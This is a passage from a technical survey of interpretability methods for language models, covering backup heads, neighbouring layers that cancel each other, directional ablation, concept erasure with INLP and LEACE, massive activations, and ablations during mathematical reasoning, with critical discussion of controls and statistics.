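Ahmad and colleagues also applied their method to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They varied the signals of two name movers in layer 9 and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights. The copy-suppression head responded most strongly, with a slope of −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next head. Five of the other six were known backup heads.

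A counterweight can still support the answer overall. With own = 3 and γ = −1, it contributes 2 in the intact model and 3 when the signal disappears. A backup head can therefore contribute more after an ablation even if it was already contributing before.

The test is less conclusive for some backups. Gong and colleagues found that the contribution of head 6 in layer 10 rose from 0.07 to 0.21, which would fit own = 0.21 and γ = −0.14, but a line can be drawn through any two measurements. When Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually, this head's slope was only −0.012, which they could not distinguish from zero. The experiments differ in several ways, including that Gong and colleagues removed three name movers and measured only direct contributions. All ten heads had reliable slopes when Ahmad and colleagues used the same kind of reference activations as in the larger models, so the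 result also depends on that choice.

They acknowledge that their law does not describe a part that barely responds in the intact model and activates only after an ablation, and that their results don't rule out such parts. The evidence therefore favours standing opposition for the parts with clear slopes, but doesn't settle how every backup works.

### Neighbouring layers that partly cancel each other

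Opposition also occurs between whole layers during ordinary processing. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. They compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

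In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or reinforced each other. The pattern was clearest in the first two-thirds of each model. It was absent in GPT-2 and Phi.

A cosine of −0.2 is much larger in magnitude than the 1/64 typical of random directions in 4,096 dimensions, but it still leaves most of a layer's output free for other purposes. If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length, the second cancels a fifth of the first, and this takes up only 4% of the second vector's squared length.

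In OLMo-7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent sign of the pattern after 5% of training, but it had appeared by 21% and then grew stronger. MLPs seem to do most of the cancelling, because their outputs oppose those of the preceding MLP and attention sublayer.

A negative cosine alone doesn't show that one layer responds to another, so the researchers multiplied a layer's contribution by amounts between 0 and 2 before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the size of the contribution. When they removed the entire contribution, the cosine often became positive, especially in early layers, which means the next layer was writing some of the missing vector back. This resembles the worked counterweight, whose contribution went from −2 to 1 under the same rule. The result also suggests that a single mechanism could produce both absorption and compensation,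 by opposing what an experimenter adds and partly replacing what an experimenter removes. Patrawala and colleagues caution that the replacement might have a separate cause, since removing a layer's whole contribution creates states that do not occur in normal use.

They then asked whether the next layer cancels pushes equally in all directions or only in certain ones. For a small push, a layer's response is approximately a matrix, called the Jacobian, multiplied by the push. They averaged this matrix with its transpose and found the eigenvectors of the result, which are the directions it only stretches, shrinks or reverses. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue μ, and a push of size 1 along it has size 1 + μ after the layer adds its response. An eigenvalue of −1 cancels the push, 0 leaves it unchanged and 0.5 makes it 50% larger.

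They examined 50 cases in which neighbouring layers opposed each other. For each, they took the 50 eigenvectors most prominent in the earlier layer's contribution. The eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the next layer cancelled some directions almost entirely and strengthened others. In 50 cases without opposition, the eigenvalues clustered around 0.

These calculations cover only part of what the layers do. The 50 directions accounted for just over 15% of the variance in the earlier contribution, and averaging the matrix with its transpose hides any response perpendicular to the push. A layer could therefore move a signal from one direction to another, so an eigenvalue of −1 doesn't prove that the information is gone.

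Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer adds several possible features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might keep only millions. Consistent with this, opposition was more common on numbers, dates and punctuation than on many ordinary words, and it increased later in a text. But they did not test whether the cancelled directions represent features that didn't fit the context.

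Cancellation between neighbouring layers cannot explain all compensation or absorption, because GPT-2 lacks this pattern and still shows both. Its backup heads compensate for missing name-mover heads, and its layers produce activation plateaus.

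## Projecting out one direction, then several

When one attention head is deleted, another may still supply the same signal. Directional ablation avoids this by removing everything along a direction, whichever parts of the model produced it. In several experiments, removing one direction found by comparing examples cut a behaviour by half or more, though rarely completely, while removing a random direction changed almost nothing. Researchers who tried to remove a property entirely found it easy to stop a linear probe from detecting the property, but much harder to tell whether the model could still use it.

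### What the projection removes and what it leaves

After directional ablation, the component along v is zero for every token, so a part of the model that reads only this component receives the same value on every input. A reading along another direction w falls by (w·v)(v·x), where x is the activation before ablation. For example, if v·x is 4 and w·v is 0.3, the reading falls by 1.2. Readings along directions perpendicular to v stay the same.

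Information about a property can remain in these other directions. If v represents that a text is in French, the model may also represent that the text mentions Paris and contains accented letters. Later layers could infer the language from those.

A property can also be encoded nonlinearly. Suppose activations without the property always have a component of 0 along some direction, while activations with it have a component of −1 in three quarters of cases and 3 in the rest. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing from this direction. But an MLP consists of neurons that respond past a threshold, and it could detect the property every time with one neuron that responds below −0.5 and another that responds above 0.5.

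If researchers remove the direction at only one layer, later layers can write it back. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports such an experiment on Qwen 3.5-2B, using a direction that separates Chinese from English. Removing it at an early or middle layer left the output 89% Chinese, as before, while removing it at the final layer reduced this to 18%. When the direction was removed earlier, later layers may have restored it, or the early layers may not yet have been using it. The final-layer result is also easier to obtain, because no later layers can compensate and the ablation acts almost directly on the logits of Chinese tokens.

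Ablating a direction at every layer prevents it from returning, but may also remove other information. For example, a direction estimated at layer 40 may represent something else at layer 5.

### One direction against a random one

Llama-3.3-70B sometimes asks a clarifying question instead of answering when a request is mildly awkward, such as one for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used 100 such prompts. It computed the direction from half of them, as the average activation on prompts that led to a question minus the average on the others. It tested the direction on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

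| Intervention at all 80 layers | Clarifying questions, first test (of 50) | Second test (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 23 |
| Fitted direction removed | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction removed | 19 | 23 |

Almost all the changes were from a question to an answer. In the first test, 14 prompts switched in that direction and 2 switched the other way. In the second, 18 switched from a question to an answer and none switched the other way.

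The random control rules out less than it appears to. The paper describes the random direction as having the same norm as the fitted one, but the norm doesn't change the result of a projection. The effect of projecting out a direction depends on how much of the activation lies along it, and in this model's 8,192 dimensions, almost none typically lies along a random direction. A random-difference direction, like the control in the plateau experiments, would be a stricter test.

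An imprecise estimate of the direction could explain some of the questions that remained. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82. If both are noisy estimates of one true direction, with independent errors of similar size, removing either leaves 18% of the component along the true direction. Other directions could also carry the behaviour.

What the direction represents is also unclear. A probe on the 70-billion-parameter model predicted the response with 87% accuracy, but a probe on a 1-billion-parameter model, which had not written any of the responses, reached 72% on the same prompts. The small model's activations must reflect something about the prompts themselves, probably how ambiguous they were. Removing the direction may therefore have caused the larger model to process ambiguous prompts as if they were clear, rather than disabling a separate decision to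 ask.

One random direction is also a small sample. In a steering experiment on OLMo in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), pushing along a single random direction lowered the share of outputs classed as social by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. That direction would have misled a researcher who used it as a neutral baseline, although the chosen direction had much larger effects.

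A more informative comparison uses other meaningful properties. In Llama 3.1 8B, *LangFIR* (2026) removed two directions per layer that were specific to one language. This mainly made the model worse at predicting text in that language. Since the other languages need most of the same mechanisms, this result is hard to explain as general damage.

### Sentiment as an early example

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a direction that separates positive from negative text. They derived it from short template reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible", and five different methods gave similar directions.

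They then tested Pythia-2.8B on real film reviews that contained a comma and that it had classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and layer reduced accuracy to 62% and the logit difference by 71%. Removing random directions changed both by less than 1%. Guessing between two labels gives 50% accuracy, so the ablation removed about three quarters of the model's accuracy above chance.

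The model had copied some of the sentiment to punctuation. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points and the logit difference by 18%. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation lowered them by about as much (19 points and 17%), so this one direction seems to carry nearly all the information at commas that the task needs. Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the direction's effect passes through commas. Commas do account for 18 of the 38 points of accuracy lost, but for only a quarter of the fall in logit difference.

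In stories where one character loves parties and another hates them, Tigges and colleagues swapped activations between versions with opposite sentiments, while holding the model's attention patterns fixed. Swapping the phrases but not their commas lowered the logit difference by 38%, swapping only the commas lowered it by 37%, and swapping both lowered it by 75%. The separate effects add up to the combined effect, so by the joint-removal test, the copies at commas contribute independently of the phrases rather than serving as backups.

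Researchers also attributed refusal to a single direction. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) confirm this for refusals triggered by safety training, but find that even five directions do not reliably control refusal in general contexts.

### Removing directions until a probe fails

If a property lies along several directions, an obvious approach is to keep removing them until none is left. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this into an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

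1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove every direction the classifier reads, which for a property with two values is a single direction.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common value.

Each classifier trains on activations with the earlier directions already removed, so its direction is perpendicular to all of them. If the directions overlapped, removing a later one could reintroduce a component along an earlier one. For example, if the unit vectors v₁ and v₂ have a dot product of 0.3, and an activation has a component of 2 along v₂ after v₁ is removed, subtracting that component leaves the activation with a component of −0.6 along v₁.

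Ravfogel and colleagues first tried INLP on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. They labelled words as male or female by their component along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly. It was still 80.7% accurate after they removed ten hand-picked directions, including the one between "he" and "she", because components along other directions correlated with the he-she component well enough to recover most of the labels. Ten rounds of INLP reduced the accuracy to 54.4%, and 35 rounds reduced it to 49.3%, about chance.

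After the 35 rounds, however, a small neural network with one hidden layer could still identify the gender with 85% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this, since INLP removes only what a linear classifier can detect. A language model's MLPs are also nonlinear, so a linear probe's failure does not show that the model has lost the information.

### What a probe reads and what the model uses

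Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to find out which grammatical properties BERT relies on. BERT is an older model that fills in missing words and represents each token with 768 numbers. They removed a property from the activations after the last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

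| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy, intact | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 585 | 89.5% | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
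| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The first row supports almost no conclusion about grammar, because the removal left only 30 of the 768 dimensions and the random control did nearly as much damage. The evidence on coarse parts of speech is much better, because removing them lowered the score by 32 points, while removing 264 random directions lowered it by under 5.

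Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property hurt BERT's predictions. For example, a probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet removing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. The whole distribution over words also barely changed, so looking only at the top answer had not missed a larger effect. BERT had probably used the information in earlier layers, or never used it.

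In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid it, the intact model's accuracy was only 57%, and removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered it to 33%. This average hides how much more the removal affected grammatical words. Accuracy dropped from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In the sentences they inspected, predictions changed from "and" to "rotate" and from "of" to "say".

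They also removed part-of-speech information at a single earlier layer and trained new probes on the layers after it. With the words visible, removing it at one of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, so the information came back. Later layers probably rebuilt it from correlated or nonlinear traces, since the projection had covered every token except BERT's special markers.

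### One direction is enough to defeat a linear probe

INLP removes far more than necessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single projection along the difference between two groups' averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the remaining relationships between words less.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves why this works. If every class has the same average activation, no linear classifier can do better than ignoring its input under standard training losses, and the converse also holds. A linear classifier's average output for a class equals its output for the class's average activation, so identical averages give every class the same average output. With a convex loss, any variation around that average output can only make the loss worse.

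For a property with two values, it is therefore enough to remove the difference d between the two averages. Ordinary directional ablation along d does this, but it may change the activations more than necessary. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, finds the smallest change that makes the averages equal. With μ for the overall average and Σ for the covariance of the activations, its formula for two values simplifies to

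x' = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

Like ablation, LEACE subtracts a multiple of d, but it calculates that multiple by giving less weight to coordinates that vary a lot for other reasons. Suppose d = (1, 1), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances of 1 and 9. Ablation that keeps the average fixed subtracts d times half the sum of the two coordinates' deviations from their averages. LEACE subtracts d times the sum of 0.9 of the first deviation and 0.1 of the second. Both make the class averages equal, but the average squared change is 5 for ablation and 1.8 for LEACE.

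For a property with k values, LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 categories. LEACE removed 17 directions, while INLP removed 360 and still left some part-of-speech information readable. The methods also gave different results for where BERT uses this information. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE did little before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. At least some of the earlier evidence about layers was therefore an effect of removing hundreds of directions, rather than of removing part-of-speech information.

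The guarantee does not cover ranking activations by a linear score. In the example with components of −1 and 3, the averages are equal, so LEACE would not remove the direction. But if we rank activations by this component, one without the property scores higher than one with it 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that a linear score can still be informative when the averages are equal.

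The guarantee also applies only to the data as a whole. Suppose a positive component means "woman" in biographies of nurses and "man" in biographies of surgeons. The averages for women and men could then be equal overall, while the component still revealed gender within each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed this problem and trained each INLP classifier on a single profession in their later experiments. A language model that represents both the profession and this component could combine them to recover gender.

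### Erasing a property at every layer

Because LEACE changes so little, Belrose and colleagues could apply it at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. Starting at the first layer, they fit and apply the erasure, then run the altered activations through to the next layer before fitting again. This removes information that later layers have made linearly readable since the previous erasure. INLP removes so much that using it at several layers turns the output into gibberish.

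Researchers removed linear information about parts of speech from seven language models and measured how many bits the models needed to predict each byte of text. Fewer bits mean better prediction. SAL, an older method, removes the same information without adjusting for correlations between coordinates.

| Model | Intact | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
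| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models rely on linear information about parts of speech, though they note that SAL alone would have led them to overestimate this reliance. LEACE may also overestimate it. After LEACE scrubbing, the two larger Pythia models did worse than a predictor that uses only the frequency of each token. Losing part-of-speech information should not by itself make a model worse than a predictor that ignores context, so some of the damage must come from the unusual activations that scrubbing creates, which later layers handle poorly.

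The random control is again weak because it removes so little. Part of speech is also an unusually broad property that matters for nearly every word. Belrose and colleagues say experiments on much narrower properties are still needed.

### A few coordinates that a model cannot do without

Some models depend heavily on a few individual coordinates. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found entries in the residual stream up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these entries occur in only two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

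Massive activations stay almost the same whatever the input, so they carry very little information about it. Sun and colleagues found that they act as constant bias terms that the model cannot do without. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how, once they appear, attention in later layers concentrates on the tokens that have them.

Massive activations show that a model can depend heavily on a direction that represents little. Setting a massive activation to zero removes a constant that later layers depend on, but setting it to its usual value at that token should change little because it was already close to that value. If ablating a direction does severe damage, a useful check is to replace the component along it with its average at the same token position instead of with zero.

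Unusually large activation entries can also distort a control that ablates a random direction. Suppose one entry of an activation in 4,096 dimensions is 1,000 and the others are around 1. A random unit vector has an entry of about 1/64 in the same position, so the activation's component along it is about 16. Removing that component shifts the other entries by a vector of length 16, about a quarter of their combined length of 64. On most tokens, which have no such large entry, the same ablation would remove a component of only about 1.

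Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, report an even narrower source of massive activations. A single coordinate of the input to one MLP, at a fixed position in each model, controls whether they appear. When its value is extreme enough, the MLP's output depends mainly on a few columns of its output matrix, which already have large entries at the positions where massive activations appear. Many MLPs dampen small changes to their input, but this one can turn a change in a single coordinate into a change thousands of times larger than a typical entry.

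Yu and colleagues reported that models can depend in a similar way on single parameters, called super weights, that are critical to their function. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) retested the claim on a wider range of models. Zeroing the reported weights severely damaged OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, but the effect did not appear in every model. Large weights were not necessarily critical either, since removing the largest ones in two other models had no effect. The paper attributes the difference between models to the pattern of extreme activations in each model family.

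Super weights limit what we can infer from ablations that have no effect, even though a super weight is not a direction in activation space. A model may withstand the removal of thousands of randomly chosen weights or directions and still fail when it loses a single one that nobody tested.

### Directions that only the intervention activates

An ablation can also change the output by adding a signal the model was not using. Makelov and colleagues found that swapping a component can activate a dormant direction, and the same problem applies to directional ablation.

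Suppose u and w are perpendicular directions, and the activation is 2u on prompt A and −2u on prompt B. The component along u has no effect on later parts of the model. The component along w is normally zero, but a nonzero value would affect later parts. Let v be the equal mixture (u + w)/√2.

| Intervention | Activation on A | Activation on B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2u | −2u |
| Replace the component along v with its value on the other prompt | −2w | 2w |
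| Remove v | u − w | −u + w |
| Remove u | 0 | 0 |
| Remove w | 2u | −2u |

The output depends only on w, which was zero on both prompts. Replacing the component along v gives w opposite values on the two prompts and can reverse the answer. Removing v also activates w, at half the strength. The last two rows show that the model used neither part of v, but a researcher who saw only the rows for replacement and removal would conclude that v carries the information behind the model's answer.

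In a real model, researchers do not know u and w in advance, but they can split a candidate direction into the part that later weights read and the part those weights do not, then repeat the experiment with each. If the part that the weights read has little effect alone, the original result probably depended on a dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues argue that a changed output needs this kind of additional evidence, though they do not reject interventions on single directions.

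The risk depends on how researchers find the direction. The difference between the average activations on A and B is 4u, which contains no w because activations do not vary along w. A method that searches for the direction with the largest effect on the output is likely to include some w.

The sentiment experiments used both kinds of method. Tigges and colleagues swapped the component along a direction between positive and negative film reviews in Pythia-1.4B. The swap reversed 53.5% of the answers with a direction trained to have a large effect, 17.4% with the difference between averages, and 0.6% with a random direction. The trained direction may be a better estimate of how the model represents sentiment, or it may partly work through a dormant direction, a risk they acknowledge.

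The ablation that cut accuracy to 62% also used a trained direction, so the same doubt applies to that result. The doubt is weaker for the commas, because replacing the whole activation there with its average did about as much damage, and that didn't require choosing a direction.

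## Ablation while a model reasons

Language models tolerate many ablations when researchers score only the next token, but some ablations do far more damage when the model has to write out a solution. Removing one particular layer, or a few hundred selected attention heads, can destroy a model's ability to solve school maths problems while leaving its prose fluent. But in one large model, removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from other layers left 98% of solutions correct. There is much less evidence about removing a single direction while a model reasons.

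### Removing one layer

When Lad and colleagues deleted a layer from older models, most next-token predictions stayed the same. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) scored full solutions instead. They set all the weights in one layer to zero, had the model write its answer, and repeated this for every layer. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, along with three further-trained versions of each: one trained to follow instructions, one trained on a stronger model's solutions, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

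Removing the most important layers (layer 23 in Qwen, layers 15 and 18 in Llama) cut accuracy on two sets of maths problems by 60% to 80%. On trivia questions no layer stood out, and the largest drops were 10% to 30%. The same layers were critical for maths in all four versions of each model. Nepal and colleagues conclude that pre-training creates layers specialised for mathematical reasoning and that later training leaves them in place.

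The damaged models still wrote fluently but made arithmetic errors. One problem asked how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly worked out a rate of 0.4 pages per minute, but then wrote that 120/0.4 is 2,400 (it is 300) and gave a final answer of 30 hours instead of 5. Without layer 15, Llama wrote that 20/8 is 4, and later that 480/60 is 96. Neither model corrected its mistakes. Since most of the words in these solutions are sensible, a measure averaged over all tokens could easily miss the damage.

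Which part of a layer mattered also varied. At Llama's layer 18, removing the MLP alone did about as much damage as removing the whole layer, while removing attention alone did little. At Qwen's layer 23, both the MLP and attention contributed.

The comparison with trivia has two weaknesses. The trivia scoring was lenient, since a response counted as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it. A maths solution also takes many more steps than a trivia answer, so the ablated model has more chances to go wrong.

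### Removing heads that plan a solution

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, studied why an irrelevant sentence can make Llama-3.3-70B fail a maths problem it would otherwise solve. They divide the model's work into four stages: stripping away the story, planning the operations, filling in the numbers and computing the answer. They place planning in layers 23 to 36 of the model's 80.

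To locate this stage, they used pairs of problems that differ by one operation. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at all of one question's tokens with those from the other question. Up to layer 22, the replacement had its full effect on the probability of the right answer. By layer 36, only 21% of the effect remained, because later layers get little more information about the plan from those tokens. An ablation applied too late can therefore leave the output unchanged, even if the model relied on the same information a few layers earlier.

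They then chose heads within the planning layers:

1. They added an irrelevant clause to each problem and kept 720 cases in which the model used a number from that clause and answered wrongly.
2. In each written solution, they found the sentence that first used the number and took its first token as the target.
3. They calculated how much each head directly raised or lowered the target's score through its attention to the irrelevant clause.
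4. They selected the 163 heads that raised the score and the 134 that lowered it by more than a tiny threshold of 0.0001.

Although they call the resulting set of 297 heads compact, about 27% of the heads in these layers passed the threshold.

Next, they set the selected heads' outputs to zero the whole time the model was solving ordinary problems with no irrelevant clause. The intact model had solved all 4,752 of these problems, so accuracy before ablation was 1. They also repeated the experiment on two smaller models, choosing new heads for each.

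| Heads removed | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that raised the target | 0.06 (163 heads) | 0.00 (134) | 0.23 (118) |
| Heads that lowered the target | 0.47 (134) | 0.27 (74) | 0.00 (122) |
| Both groups | 0.02 (297) | not reported | not reported |
| Random heads from other layers | 0.98 (135 or 297) | 0.82 (134) | 0.91 (118) |

Removing the selected heads seems to specifically damage the model's ability to choose the right operations. Two annotators, who didn't know which heads were missing, read 60 failed Llama solutions for each condition. With the selected heads removed, 91% of the failures came from choosing the wrong operations, compared with 10% when random heads were removed. One problem described a fog bank that takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a 42-mile city. With the selected heads removed, the model answered that covering the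 whole city also takes 398 minutes. With random heads removed, it planned the calculation correctly but made a small arithmetic error.

The random control is weaker than it looks because all of its heads come from outside the planning layers. Nepal and colleagues found that some layers matter far more than others, so removing almost any 297 heads from layers 23 to 36 might do serious damage. Removing random heads from those layers would be a stricter control.

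The scores are also a poor guide to what each group of heads does in ordinary problems. Removing the heads that had promoted the distraction did the most damage in Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen, removing the heads that had opposed it did the most. Qu and Gomes also doubled the heads' outputs in Llama on problems where the distraction had caused a wrong answer. Doubling the opposing heads recovered 51% of the answers, compared with 33% for the promoting heads and 19% for random heads. They point out that their score measures only one route by which a head affects the output, while scaling or removing the head affects everything it does.

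Removing both groups together doesn't show whether they are redundant. In Llama, removing them separately lowers accuracy by 0.94 and 0.53, which add up to more than the 0.98 lost when both are removed. But accuracy can't fall below zero, which limits the joint loss, so the test would need to measure a logit difference instead of accuracy.

### Heads selected from a chain of thought

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition*, the heads came from cases in which reasoning went wrong. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, looked instead for heads that carry the benefit of written reasoning. They tested a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 32 simple word problems. It solved 21 when the prompt included a worked example and it wrote out its reasoning, but only 10 of the same problems when the example gave just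 the answer.

The researchers took an attention head's output at one token of the written reasoning and inserted it into the direct run, just after the words "The answer is". They repeated this for every head and every token of the reasoning. The results for individual tokens were noisy, so they averaged them by part of speech and picked the top three heads for each category.

Inserting any single head's output did not move the direct run's predictions much towards those of the run with reasoning. Inserting the selected heads' outputs together reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two runs' predictions from 0.39 to 0.24. This measure is a symmetric variant of the KL divergence and has a maximum of 0.69.

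Dura and colleagues then set the selected heads to zero while the model solved the same problems. The table shows how many of the 32 problems it solved, including when it was given only the equation.

| Heads removed | Bare equation | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Selected from the written reasoning | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Selected by their response to random activations | 6 | 2 | 4 |
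| Chosen at random | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Removing the selected heads did more damage than removing random ones, but the third row makes it doubtful that the selected heads are specific to reasoning. Dura and colleagues found the heads in that row by inserting random numbers and keeping the heads that happened to move the output in the right direction. This procedure tends to pick heads that are sensitive to any disturbance, and removing them did nearly as much damage as removing the selected heads.

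Dura and colleagues group the failures into several types. The model could lose the phrase that introduces its final answer, mix in material from the worked example, or corrupt the numbers. A model can lose the final phrase without making a reasoning error, and one that mixes in the worked example may reason correctly about the wrong problem. They therefore describe the heads as supporting reasoning and don't claim to have found a circuit devoted to it.

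### How small losses can add up

Suppose each step of a solution is correct with probability r, the steps are independent, and the model never corrects a mistake. A solution with n steps is then correct with probability rⁿ. At 98% reliability per step, 30 steps give

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

The measured loss would be 2% in an experiment on single steps and 45% in one on complete solutions. Correction reduces the loss (last column).

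| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 30 steps | 30 steps, half of the errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% | 86% |
| 98% | 90% | 55% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% | 47% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% | 21% |

This arithmetic could also explain the contrast between maths and trivia. If removing a layer spoils 24% of steps, accuracy falls by 24% on one-step questions and by 75% on five-step problems. Both figures are within the ranges that Nepal and colleagues report. Maths could therefore look much more fragile because it takes more steps, even if the layer were equally important to every kind of step.

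However, the number of steps can't explain why layer 23 stands out on maths and not on trivia, because a maths problem needs the same number of steps whichever layer is removed. That pattern suggests some layers matter more for certain kinds of step. The faulty divisions in the sample solutions fit this explanation, although a few examples can't establish it. Both explanations could be true, since removing a layer could mainly affect arithmetic and the errors could accumulate over several calculations.

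The share of changed next-token predictions is too high to use as the error rate in this formula, because most changes probably affect only the wording. If 5% of tokens changed and every change were fatal to the solution, only 0.6% of 100-token solutions would remain correct. When Qu and Gomes removed 297 random heads from Llama-3.3-70B, 98% of complete solutions remained correct. If a typical solution has 150 tokens, that is about one fatal, uncorrected change per 7,400 tokens.

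Errors may also cluster in certain problems, so even a correct average for single steps doesn't determine an ablation's effect on full solutions. If an ablation makes a model fail every step of 2% of problems and no steps of the others, the model gets 98% of steps and 98% of full solutions right, however long the solutions are.

To test whether errors compound, researchers could give the intact and ablated models the same correct partial solutions and score only the next step. They could then multiply each model's step reliabilities and compare the product with its accuracy on complete solutions. Accuracy above the product would suggest that errors cluster or that the model corrects them, while accuracy below it would suggest that one mistake makes the next more likely.

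The ablation experiments described here don't make this comparison, and the closest evidence comes from Dura and colleagues, who removed heads both when the model wrote out its reasoning and when it answered directly. With random heads removed, the model lost 5 of its 10 correct direct answers and 9 of the 21 it had reached through reasoning, so the share lost was no larger when it wrote out its steps. With the selected heads removed, it lost 6 of the 10 direct answers and all 21 of the others, as compounding would predict. But the researchers had chosen those heads using the written reasoning, so the heads may simply matter more there. Both comparisons used only 32 short problems, so they provide little evidence about long solutions.

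### From many directions to one

A model that reasons poorly after losing a layer or a set of heads may still reason well after losing one direction. Each head in Llama-3.3-70B can write along 128 directions, so the 38 heads that Qu and Gomes removed at layer 36 alone could together affect up to 4,864 of the residual stream's 8,192 dimensions. Removing a whole layer can affect all 8,192.

Suppose a layer adds 0.2 to the right answer's margin along each of 20 perpendicular directions, and the total margin is 3. Removing the layer lowers the margin by 4 and changes the answer. Removing one of those directions from the layer's output lowers the margin by only 0.2, so the answer stays the same. Removing the direction from the residual stream might do more damage, since it would also remove what other layers had added along that direction.

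Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, did intervene on a single direction during reasoning tasks. They compared ordinary Qwen2.5 models with versions trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model that produces long solutions. For each question, they took the direction v that the unembedding uses to score the right answer's token. At one layer, they changed the activation x at the last token to

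x' = x − αv(v·x)

and had the model generate a new response. They tried doses α of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. The table shows how often the final answer switched between right and wrong, in either direction. Each range covers the four layers they tested.

| Model | Questions per test | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Planning (ProsQA) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
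|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 7–23% | 5–8% | 0–7% |
| R1-trained 7B | 60 | 5–12% | 25–38% | 0–5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20 | 5–25% | 10–30% | 0% |
| R1-trained 32B | 20 | 10–40% | 10–55% | 5–10% |

The highest figure, 55%, represents 11 of 20 questions. Even if the researchers had planned only that test, its 95% interval would run from about 34% to 74%. Because it is the largest of 48 results, it probably overstates the effect.

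Li and colleagues acknowledge that reporting the strongest dose inflates the results further. If each of four doses had an independent 15% chance of changing whether an answer was correct, at least one would do so on 48% of questions. The inflation was probably smaller, because the real doses aren't independent and the researchers chose among them by the answer's probability rather than its correctness. Reporting results at each fixed dose would avoid the problem.

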